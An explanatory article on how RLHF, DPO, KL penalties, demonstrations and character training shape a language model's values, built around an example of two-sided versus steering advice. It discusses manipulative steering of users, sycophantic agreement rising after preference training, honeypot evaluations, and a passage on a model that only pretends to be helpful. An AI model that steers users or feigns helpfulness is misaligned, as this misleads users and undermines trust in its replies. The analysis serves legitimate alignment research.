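# How demonstrations, pretraining data and character training shape a model's values outside the reward model

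## How a chat model is trained and what a reward model leaves out

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers turn it into a chat model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in several stages of training. Each stage has its own data and measure of success, and each can affect what the finished model treats as a good answer, including how frank to be, when to refuse and whether to take sides. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is the stage designed specifically to bring in people's preferences. The model also picks up values at other stages, and researchers disagree about how lasting those values are.

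### The stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers published all the data and code. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion tokens of midtraining, which is continued pretraining on selected data before any chat training. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

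Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to raise the probability of those replies, token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations covered some 13,000 prompts. From here on, we call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over replies y to a prompt x.

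People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next stage runs on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; nine replies yield 36 pairs. With rankings for 33,000 prompts they trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer produces a single number r(x, y) instead of the next token. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to choices. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ at

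σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Write y⁺ for the reply the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and a score has no meaning as an absolute amount of goodness. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

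In the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates replies to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a cost for straying from the reference policy π₀, which is the model as it stood when this stage began:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own replies, so a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's replies within the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the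 policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy and trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops the value model, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. Preference optimisation is the general name for training on comparisons, with or without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with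 verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the answer instead of relying on comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method, giving 10 points for a correct solution to a maths problem or a reply that obeyed a checkable instruction, and 0 for anything else.

Current pipelines combine several of these. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 comparison pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts, with no KL penalty in the last stage. Recipes differ a good deal between developers, and Lambert describes several 2026 models whose final step merges the skills of nine or more specialist models into one.

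An explicit reward model has become optional, but preference comparisons still shape behaviour that people care about. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning siding with the user regardless of merit, more than doubled after the DPO stage and remained elevated through RLVR.

### Two replies, one score

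Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has early dementia and asks what she should do. She could move back to her home town to look after him, giving up a job she spent ten years working towards, or she could find him a good care home and visit. A two-sided reply sets out the case for each option and asks her which loss she could least bear. A steering reply is equally long and warm and contains nothing false, but it selects and orders its points so that she concludes she should move home. The reward model gives both replies a score of 1.8.

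Many people would say that these replies differ in an important way, because only the first leaves the decision with her. This is a value distinction, meaning a difference between two responses or two motives that matters to the people whose values are at stake. A reward model almost never gives two replies exactly the same score, but for training purposes they are effectively tied if the gap is tiny or changes direction from prompt to prompt.

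Perhaps a reward model fitted to thousands of human judgements could end up there because the labellers missed the difference. To catch the steering, a labeller has to notice what a fluent answer leaves out. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by setting the log-odds of choosing a reply equal to a default term (habit, or the order on the screen) plus a·Δ, where Δ is the difference in value that the labeller would find on full reflection and a is the attention the comparison gets. If the default is zero, a true difference of 2 with attention of 0.05 gives log-odds of 0.1, so the labeller picks the better reply 52.5% of the time. A true difference of 0.1 with attention of 1 gives the same percentage. In Xing's terms, the first comparison is hard because hidden and the second is hard because close, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats both as a small gap in value.

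Collecting more labels is a weak remedy. Even when attention is known, the number of labels a developer needs to tell which reply is better grows as 1/(aΔ)², so halving attention quadruples that number. Xing proves that when attention and habit are both unknown, no amount of comparison data can separate them from value on its own.

Other labellers will notice the steering but disagree about whether it is a fault, since some people who ask for advice want a recommendation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Over three quarters of the disagreements were partly due to things like length, complexity or a vague prompt, where neither side had made a mistake.

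Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data, a single score fitted to the choices of people with different preferences ranks replies by Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. Two replies with the same Borda count get the same score, no matter who liked them or why. They give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. Poorer students then miss information they need, in exchange for a small benefit to the majority.

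When annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, a trained reward model can do worse than giving both the same score. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored such replies about as far apart as replies on which everyone agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. The woman's chatbot would then learn one group's taste in advice, and the scores would not show that the annotators had disagreed.

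Some direct evidence suggests that a single score per reply cannot capture everything in people's choices. If scores explained all the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) would sum to zero. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models. No set of scores could fit 4.2% of the pattern, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is small but unlikely to be chance, and Xing points out that pooling different prompts and voters could create it even if every voter paid full attention. This test cannot detect distinctions that voters never notice, which makes losing them more worrying.

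Style can also distort what a reward model learns. A labeller's single choice between replies combines correctness, safety, tone and clarity, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues that a reward model trained only on that choice may learn shallow regularities, such as a preference for longer or more polite replies. The two replies about the father match in length and warmth, so a reward model that relies on those cues can't distinguish them.

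Or the training data may contain no case like this one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the choice of data determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. The missing distinctions start to matter once a policy is trained against the model's scores. InstructGPT's comparison prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's API. Nearly 46% asked the model to generate text, and only 8.4% counted as chat, the category most likely to include a question about an ailing parent. If no pair in the data compares a two-sided reply with a steering one, no term in the loss pushes their scores apart, and any gap between them is a by-product of what the model learned from other pairs.

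### The information-loss claim

These failures support the argument that the quality of the reward model limits alignment. During reinforcement learning, people's preferences reach the policy only through the score. If two replies both score 1.8, the reward favours them equally, and neither more training nor a better algorithm can teach the policy from those scores that one is better. People's values shape the labels, the labels shape the scores and the scores shape the policy, so a policy that learns only from the reward cannot learn a distinction that was lost at an earlier step. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) lists among the assumptions behind this kind of training that the reward model captures human preferences. Where it does not, better optimisation only moves the policy closer to the wrong target.

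Switching to DPO or RLVR does not solve this problem. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues show that it fits an implicit reward to the same comparisons under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. RLVR helps even less, because no program can check whether the woman should move home.

The argument holds for a policy that learns only from the reward. Applying its conclusion to real chat models requires assuming that values reach the policy only through the reward, and the training pipeline gives reason to doubt that. A policy enters reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining and SFT, and the KL penalty, where developers use one, keeps it close to them. With that penalty, if two replies earn equal reward, the objective leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference policy. The habits that persist may be bad ones. For example, a starting model with a strong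 tendency to persuade would keep steering users.

A developer who wants the policy to favour the two-sided reply can use four other methods. Demonstrations in the SFT stage show whole replies, so a collection full of two-sided advice can teach the habit whether or not a reward model scores it. Pretraining mixing, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx, adds the ordinary next-word loss on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning updates. Character training turns a constitution, a written description of the values and behaviour the developer wants, into example conversations for fine-tuning. Synthetic documents are machine-written articles, stories or papers in the style of pretraining text that teach the model facts or values by describing how it should behave.

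Most of this teaching happens before reinforcement learning begins, so it has to last through later training that may not reinforce it or may work against it. Persistence is the extent to which an effect is still measurable after that training. One way to measure it is a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. How demanding the test is depends on the training that comes before the evaluation. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on the synthetic-document route, put its models through SFT and DPO but left RLVR for future work.

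## When the starting model can supply what the reward lacks

Information theory makes the information-loss claim precise. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when the two are independent. Write V for people's values, C for the comparisons, R for the reward model and Π for the finished policy, and suppose that each depends on the values only through the one before it:

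V → C → R → Π.

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem about such chains, then gives

I(V; Π) ≤ I(V; R) ≤ I(V; C).

No step in the chain can recover information that an earlier step lost. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for reward, that processing what an agent knows can never raise the reward it can collect.

Let V be whether people would, on reflection, want the two-sided reply or the steering one, with both equally likely at the outset. Xing's inattentive labeller, who picks the better reply 52.5% of the time, supplies about 0.0018 bits of information about V per comparison. A labeller who never notices the steering supplies none, even over a million comparisons.

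*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) attributes part of the loss to the labeller. It models labelling as two steps, from values to internal judgements and from those judgements to feedback. The step with less capacity limits how much information the feedback can carry, which sets a minimum error rate. If M value systems are equally likely, each calls for a different action and the feedback carries K bits, any learner acts wrongly at least 1 − (K + 1)/log₂ M of the time. With 16 value systems and one bit of feedback, the minimum is half the time. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the error rate below this minimum, but this assumes the capacity stays fixed. Information from independent judgements of the same question adds up, so more labels do help with Xing's labeller, though slowly.

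Demonstrations and documents break the chain, because people write them and what people write depends on their values. Call this material D. The policy now depends on the values through R and D together, and the bound becomes

I(V; Π) ≤ I(V; R, D) = I(V; R) + I(V; D | R).

The last term is what D reveals about the values to someone who already knows the reward model. If the reward model carries no information about steering, the old bound was zero and the new one is I(V; D). A demonstration from a writer who 80% of the time produces the kind of reply people want carries 0.28 bits, about 150 times as much as one inattentive comparison. Cao's limit on how far training data can move a model likewise contains one term for the capacity of the feedback and a separate one for what the surrounding context reveals about people's values.

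Even with a higher upper bound, the policy may not keep the information, because reinforcement learning could erase everything the demonstrations taught. The next step is to examine which policy the reinforcement learning objective favours.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. KL-penalised reinforcement learning chooses a probability π(y) for each reply so as to maximise

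Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the probabilities summing to 1. Here π₀ is the reference policy, which many papers write as π_ref. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

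Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Exponentiate, put the prompt back in, and the optimum is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this is the only optimum. The whole objective equals β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ), and since a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, every other policy does worse.

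Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β exaggerates the update. With β = 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if the same evidence were counted ten times.

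The result also holds for an agent that takes many steps, if the whole sequence of steps is treated as the reply. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve agents built on models whose weights the researchers could not train. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel and rates them with a separately trained value function. It tends to drop attempts with poor ratings and copies the better ones. This draws approximate samples from the posterior while the model, which is the prior, stays fixed. Given enough computation at test time, the method outperformed agents trained with GRPO.

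### Equal rewards leave the odds alone

Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β ).

If the two replies have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference policy. Similarly, in Bayesian updating, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change their odds.

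GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat this as a defect. If the reference policy makes one of several correct answers much more likely than the others, so does the trained policy, and lowering β doesn't make the others any more likely relative to it. But the same property helps the developer when the starting model has a value that the reward model doesn't capture.

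In the example of the woman whose father has dementia, suppose demonstrations have taught the reference policy to give the two-sided reply four times as often as the steering one. Both replies score 1.8. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies each probability by e¹⁸ (about 66 million) and divides it by the same Z, so the two-sided reply is still four times as likely as the steering one.

The table shows the share that the two-sided reply keeps at the optimum when the reward model errs slightly in favour of steering. The second column converts the reward gap back into the proportion of labellers who would prefer the steering reply under the Bradley–Terry model.

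| Reward gap in favour of steering | Labellers predicted to prefer steering | Two-sided share, β = 1 | Two-sided share, β = 0.1 | Two-sided share, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 79% | 71% | about 0% |
| 0.139 | 53.5% | 78% | 50% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 71% | 2.6% | about 0% |

The break-even gap is β times the natural logarithm of the reference odds, here 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.139. A reward model that predicts labellers will favour steering by 53.5 to 46.5 therefore cancels the starting model's 4:1 odds in favour of the two-sided reply. Much higher starting odds don't add much protection. At this β, reference odds of 99:1 offset a reward gap of only 0.46, and the two-sided reply would need starting odds of about 594:1 to remain favoured 4:1 after a gap of 0.5.

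Errors can also favour the better reply. A gap of 0.05 in the other direction would raise its share from 80% to 87%. But a developer relying on the starting model cannot know which reply the error favours, because the reward model does not represent the distinction.

The formula also preserves the preferences of a bad starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reply with zero reference probability stays at zero under any finite reward. Language models give almost every reply some probability, but it can be astronomically small. If the two-sided reply starts out a millionth as likely as the steering one, equal rewards preserve that ratio. At β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score the two-sided reply about 1.4 higher to make the two equally likely. In practice, the policy would have to produce such a reply during training before the reward could reinforce it.

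Even with a correct reward model, the trained policy inherits the reference policy's leanings. Suppose 60% of people prefer the two-sided reply and the reward gap reflects that exactly. With β = 1 and even reference odds, the trained policy gives that reply 60% of the time. If the reference policy instead favours steering by 99 to 1, the trained policy gives the two-sided reply only 1.5% of the time, with the same reward and β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, warns that it could wipe out minority opinions, and shows that replacing the KL divergence with other common divergences does not prevent it.

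Some methods for restoring lost diversity would remove the protection that ties in reward offer. When the reference policy rarely gives a good reply, GX-Chen and colleagues' method raises that reply's reward until all good replies are equally likely. In the example, it would add 0.139 to the steering reply's score and change the odds between the two replies from 4:1 to 1:1. That is sensible if the replies are two correct proofs, but here it would erase the reference policy's preference, which is the only part of the system that distinguishes them.

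### What moves the odds in practice

Scores are almost never exactly tied, so the odds depend on stray gaps between them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents idiosyncratic biases in four reward models trained on the same preference dataset and examines whether the biases come from that data. At β = 0.1, a stray gap of only 0.139 points in favor of one phrasing affects the odds as much as the habit the demonstrations taught.

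Some of these gaps are systematic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which annotators prefer familiar text to unfamiliar text of the same quality. Suppose the score contains an extra term α · log π₀(y), which rewards replies for being likely under the reference policy. The optimum then raises the reference odds to the power 1 + α/β, which strengthens whichever habit the model already had. If α equals β, 4:1 odds become 16:1, whether they favour the two-sided reply or steering.

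Equal average scores are not enough either. Two-sided and steering replies can each be worded in countless ways, and different wordings get different scores. The odds between the two kinds depend on the average of exp(r/β) within each, which the highest-scoring wordings dominate. Suppose scores within each kind follow a bell curve with the same mean, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 for two-sided replies and 0.2 for steering ones. At β = 0.1, the wider spread alone multiplies the odds of steering by about 4.5, and the two-sided share drops from 80% to 47%. Reward model scores probably do vary more for persuasive writing, though nobody seems to have measured this for steering.

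The size of β matters as much as the size of the errors, and developers have reasons to keep it small. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models with the KL penalty set to 0.001, the documented default of its training recipe, and to 0.1. The smaller value left task performance intact, while the larger one reduced it by more than five percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. These values do not transfer directly to a preference-based reward model, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β and the scales differ. Still, if a developer did use 0.001 with the scores in the example, the break-even gap would be 0.0014, equivalent to labellers favouring steering by 50.03% to 49.97%.

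Other recipes keep the penalty but change the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training, because the accumulated penalty would otherwise stall progress. If each round reached its optimum, exact ties would remain after any number of resets, but errors would compound. A gap of 0.05 over three rounds would act like a gap of 0.15 in one, so the two-sided share would be 47% instead of 71%.

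Many current recipes, including Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, omit the KL term. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale training recipes that succeeded without it. The paper calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not repair the reward.

Without the penalty, the objective no longer determines the odds. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the top-scoring texts. If several texts tie for the top, any division of probability among them is equally good, so 4:1, 1:1 and 0:1 are all optimal. Dymetman shows that a vanishingly small penalty is very different from none. For example, suppose a program checks five possible answers with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and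 only the first three are correct. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, so the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their relative odds. When β is exactly zero, a policy that always gives the first answer is just as good.

Which of the tied policies training reaches then depends on the route. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with one adjustable number per reply. The log-odds between replies i and j change at the rate

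pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ,

where p is a reply's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Two replies with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the likelier one has the larger p. As long as both are better than average, it pulls ahead.

Suppose the policy gives the two-sided reply 40% of the time, the steering reply 10% and plainly bad replies the other 50%. The first two earn the same reward, and the bad replies earn one point less. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, by the time training has cut the bad replies to 5%, the odds of the two-sided reply over the steering reply have risen from 4:1 to nearly 14:1. The drift slows as the bad replies disappear, because the other replies' advantage shrinks with them. In this example the drift strengthens the value that the demonstrations taught, but a model that started out favouring steering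 would have drifted just as far the other way. Sinha and colleagues correct for the drift by dividing each reply's reward by the reply's probability, which makes equally rewarded replies equally likely. Like GX-Chen and colleagues' fix, this would erase the original 4:1 preference for the two-sided reply.

With a KL penalty, the optimum is still 4:1, so a long enough run would correct this drift. Real runs stop well before then, and they adjust a network's weights instead of choosing each reply's probability separately. There may be no setting of the weights that produces the optimal distribution, a possibility Korbak and colleagues also raise.

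Dymetman gives a small example in which this matters. A policy writes three-symbol sequences from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the ideal distribution over the nine correct sequences. With β at 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β at 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. In both cases, the six correct sequences that mix symbols nearly disappear, though they hold about 49% of the probability in the ideal distribution. Other settings of the same policy come far closer to the ideal, but the collapsed one scores higher on the objective because it is correct more often. Dymetman presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. Large language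 models are far more flexible than this toy policy, but their targets are also far more complicated.

Even when the reward model scores two answers to a prompt exactly equally, training on other prompts can change which one the language model favours. The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the reward model favours brisk, decisive answers to programming questions, training may also make the language model more decisive about a father's care, although no reward on that topic favoured decisiveness. The measurements on models trained with demonstrations address how far PPO shifts habits in practice.

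A more basic objection is that explicit KL penalties do little more than stop training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained policies against imperfect proxies of it. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner; at a given KL distance from the starting model, the score was the same whatever the penalty. Because runs with a penalty also showed a wider gap between proxy and gold score, the paper set the penalty to zero in its other reinforcement learning experiments. It adds that PPO has an implicit penalty, which keeps the policy near a recent version of itself rather than the original model.

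The finding weakens the case for relying on the penalty. But the gold score is an average, and it doesn't change when the odds shift between two replies that the gold model scores equally. The penalised policies also differed from the unpenalised ones, since they had a wider gap between the two scores at the same distance. We therefore can't tell from those runs whether the penalty preserved habits that early stopping would have lost.

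Stopping training early also protects the starting model's habits, but more crudely. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy at KL divergence d from its starting point can have changed the probability of any kind of reply by at most √(d/2). If the divergence on the woman's prompt is 0.02, the two-sided share cannot have fallen from 80% to below 70%. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the inequality guarantees no protection. The exact optimum preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded replies at any divergence, so in a long training run it matters whether the penalty holds the policy near that optimum or training simply stops partway.

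### A tie between replies and a tie between motives

A reward can fail to separate two motives, as well as two replies to the same prompt. A motive here means a rule inside the network that could be producing its replies. Suppose training rewards two-sided advice on every prompt that asks for help with a decision. One policy gives such advice because the decision belongs to the user, and another because such advice tends to win approval. Their replies have identical probabilities on the training prompts, so both policies earn the same reward and incur the same KL penalty.

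Then the woman writes that she has decided to move home and only wants to hear that she is right. The first policy's reply respects her choice but still mentions the job she is about to give up, while the second policy's reply only congratulates her.

The formula for π* does not cover this case. It sets the odds between replies to prompts on which training computes a reward, and both policies can be exactly optimal on all of those prompts. If no training prompt resembles her new message, neither the reward nor the penalty applies to it directly, and the reply depends on how the network generalises. The prior and posterior in Korbak and colleagues' account are distributions over texts, not motives. Applying Bayes' rule to the two motives instead would leave their odds unchanged when the evidence for each is equal, but a network trained by gradient descent need not behave like a weighted mixture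 of motives. Training that makes the better motive more likely at the start may well help, but the tie result cannot guarantee it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty, treating fine-tuning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a pretrained model, much as a prompt does. A reward for helpfulness might condition the model on the text coming from a very helpful AI, or equally on it coming from an AI that is pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the reward.

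The data-processing bound still applies when the choice is between two motives. Scores on replies that both motives would produce contain no information about which motive people want, but a document that explains why the decision should stay with the user does. Checking whether a network takes up that explanation and acts on it in new situations requires a different test from checking whether it keeps a 4:1 habit. When two replies get the same score, a developer can sample answers to the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning and compare the odds. That comparison can't distinguish two motives that produce the same replies, so the developer has to find prompts on which the motives lead to different ones.

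## Demonstrations and the values they set

For a prompt x and a demonstrated reply y, supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −log π(y | x),

averaged over all the examples. The developer may only want the model to follow instructions and write tidy paragraphs, but copying the reply's opinions lowers the loss just as copying its format does.

The text of a reply determines its stance s (two-sided or steering, for instance). So π(y | x) = π(s | x) · π(y | x, s), and the loss for one example is

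−log π(s | x) − log π(y | x, s).

The term with π(y | x, s) measures how well the model predicts the wording, given the stance, and the other term depends only on the stance. If 80% of the demonstrations for some kind of question are two-sided, the average of that other term is lowest when the model gives two-sided replies 80% of the time. Contractors who happened to write that way, without being asked, would give the model the 4:1 odds in the example of the woman whose father has dementia. Equal rewards for the two stances would then leave those odds unchanged, provided that later training reached its KL-penalised optimum.

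Real datasets rarely contain many replies to the same question, so the model has to generalise. A dataset with no questions about ailing parents may still contain thousands of replies that tell people what to do, and the model can then do the same when someone asks about an ailing parent.

### Tracking stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how quickly this happens. They define a model's value on a topic as the mix of stances in its answers to questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we stop immigration?"

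Their questions come from PRISM, a set of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped them by meaning and removed the purely factual ones. They kept 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate action and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities gives three shares per topic that add up to 1.

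Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 92% of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched on 93% of 25,000 answers. But the labeling scheme fits some topics badly. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a model to prefer answers opposing racism, and the share of answers classed as supporting "racism" rose by 0.18, perhaps because GPT-4o counted support for fighting racism as support for the topic.

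Two numbers summarise each training stage. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's share from the start to the end of the stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two popular datasets whose makers did not set out to teach political opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

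On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run lasted about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15. The other models and topics followed the same general pattern.

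The difference comes from the datasets. When the researchers classified the examples that most resembled their test questions, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals or near-refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. So the model had mostly learned GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer, which is a different value from even-handedness, although the stance measure counts both as neutral. A developer who wanted a chatbot to give the woman two-sided advice could train it on WildChat, see the share of neutral answers rise, and end up with a chatbot that avoids her question.

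### Preference pairs that agree on values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preference data, to see whether it would change the stances. They used UltraFeedback, in which AI-written replies carry ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each supplied about 61,000 pairs. Besides PPO and DPO they tested SimPO, which drops the reference policy. With |y| for the length of a reply in tokens, its loss is

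−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

where γ is a margin by which the preferred reply should win. In SimPO, β only scales the comparison and does not hold the policy near its starting point.

The paper concludes that preference training on these datasets causes little or no drift in values, which is fair for some of the results, such as PPO's increase of 0.05 in supportive answers on abortion. But on climate, with UltraFeedback, PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, with most of the increase coming from neutral answers. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 increase in support for immigration after supervised training on Alpaca. DPO hardly changed support on climate, but it moved 0.10 of the total from neutral answers to opposing ones.

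Bhatia and colleagues suggest the shifts were not larger because the preferred and rejected replies in the data usually took similar stances. They ran the stance classifier on both replies in each pair and computed the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the replies have the same mix of stances and √2, about 1.41, if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. In both datasets most pairs were close to 0, and the replies differed mainly in length, tone and style. The researchers call this a low value gap.

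This is an empirical example of the failure the information-loss claim describes, because few of these pairs could train a reward model to score support for immigration differently from opposition to it.

Even when the typical pair in a large preference dataset has a low value gap, some pairs have a high one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one reply was clearly closer to a given value. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and found 4,000 such pairs for each of 49. They dropped the other 17 because the datasets had too few examples. DPO on the selected pairs moved models towards the chosen value. Public data therefore contains a usable signal for most of these values, but the other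 pairs dilute it. Developers would probably have to write new comparisons for the remaining 17.

Small differences between replies can also add up. If the preferred reply were slightly more supportive in nearly every pair, training would push the policy steadily toward more supportive replies. The distance between two replies has no direction, so by that measure such a dataset would look much like one in which the small differences cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation for the climate results, but work on Olmo 3 makes it plausible. *Where do LLM values come from* tracked the 7-billion-parameter instruct model through its training stages, using 43,960 queries that each set two of 265 values against each other. It reports large changes in the ranking of values during supervised training and again during DPO. Values related to safety rose in the supervised stage and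 fell in the DPO stage, so in this case ordinary preference training undid part of what the demonstrations had taught.

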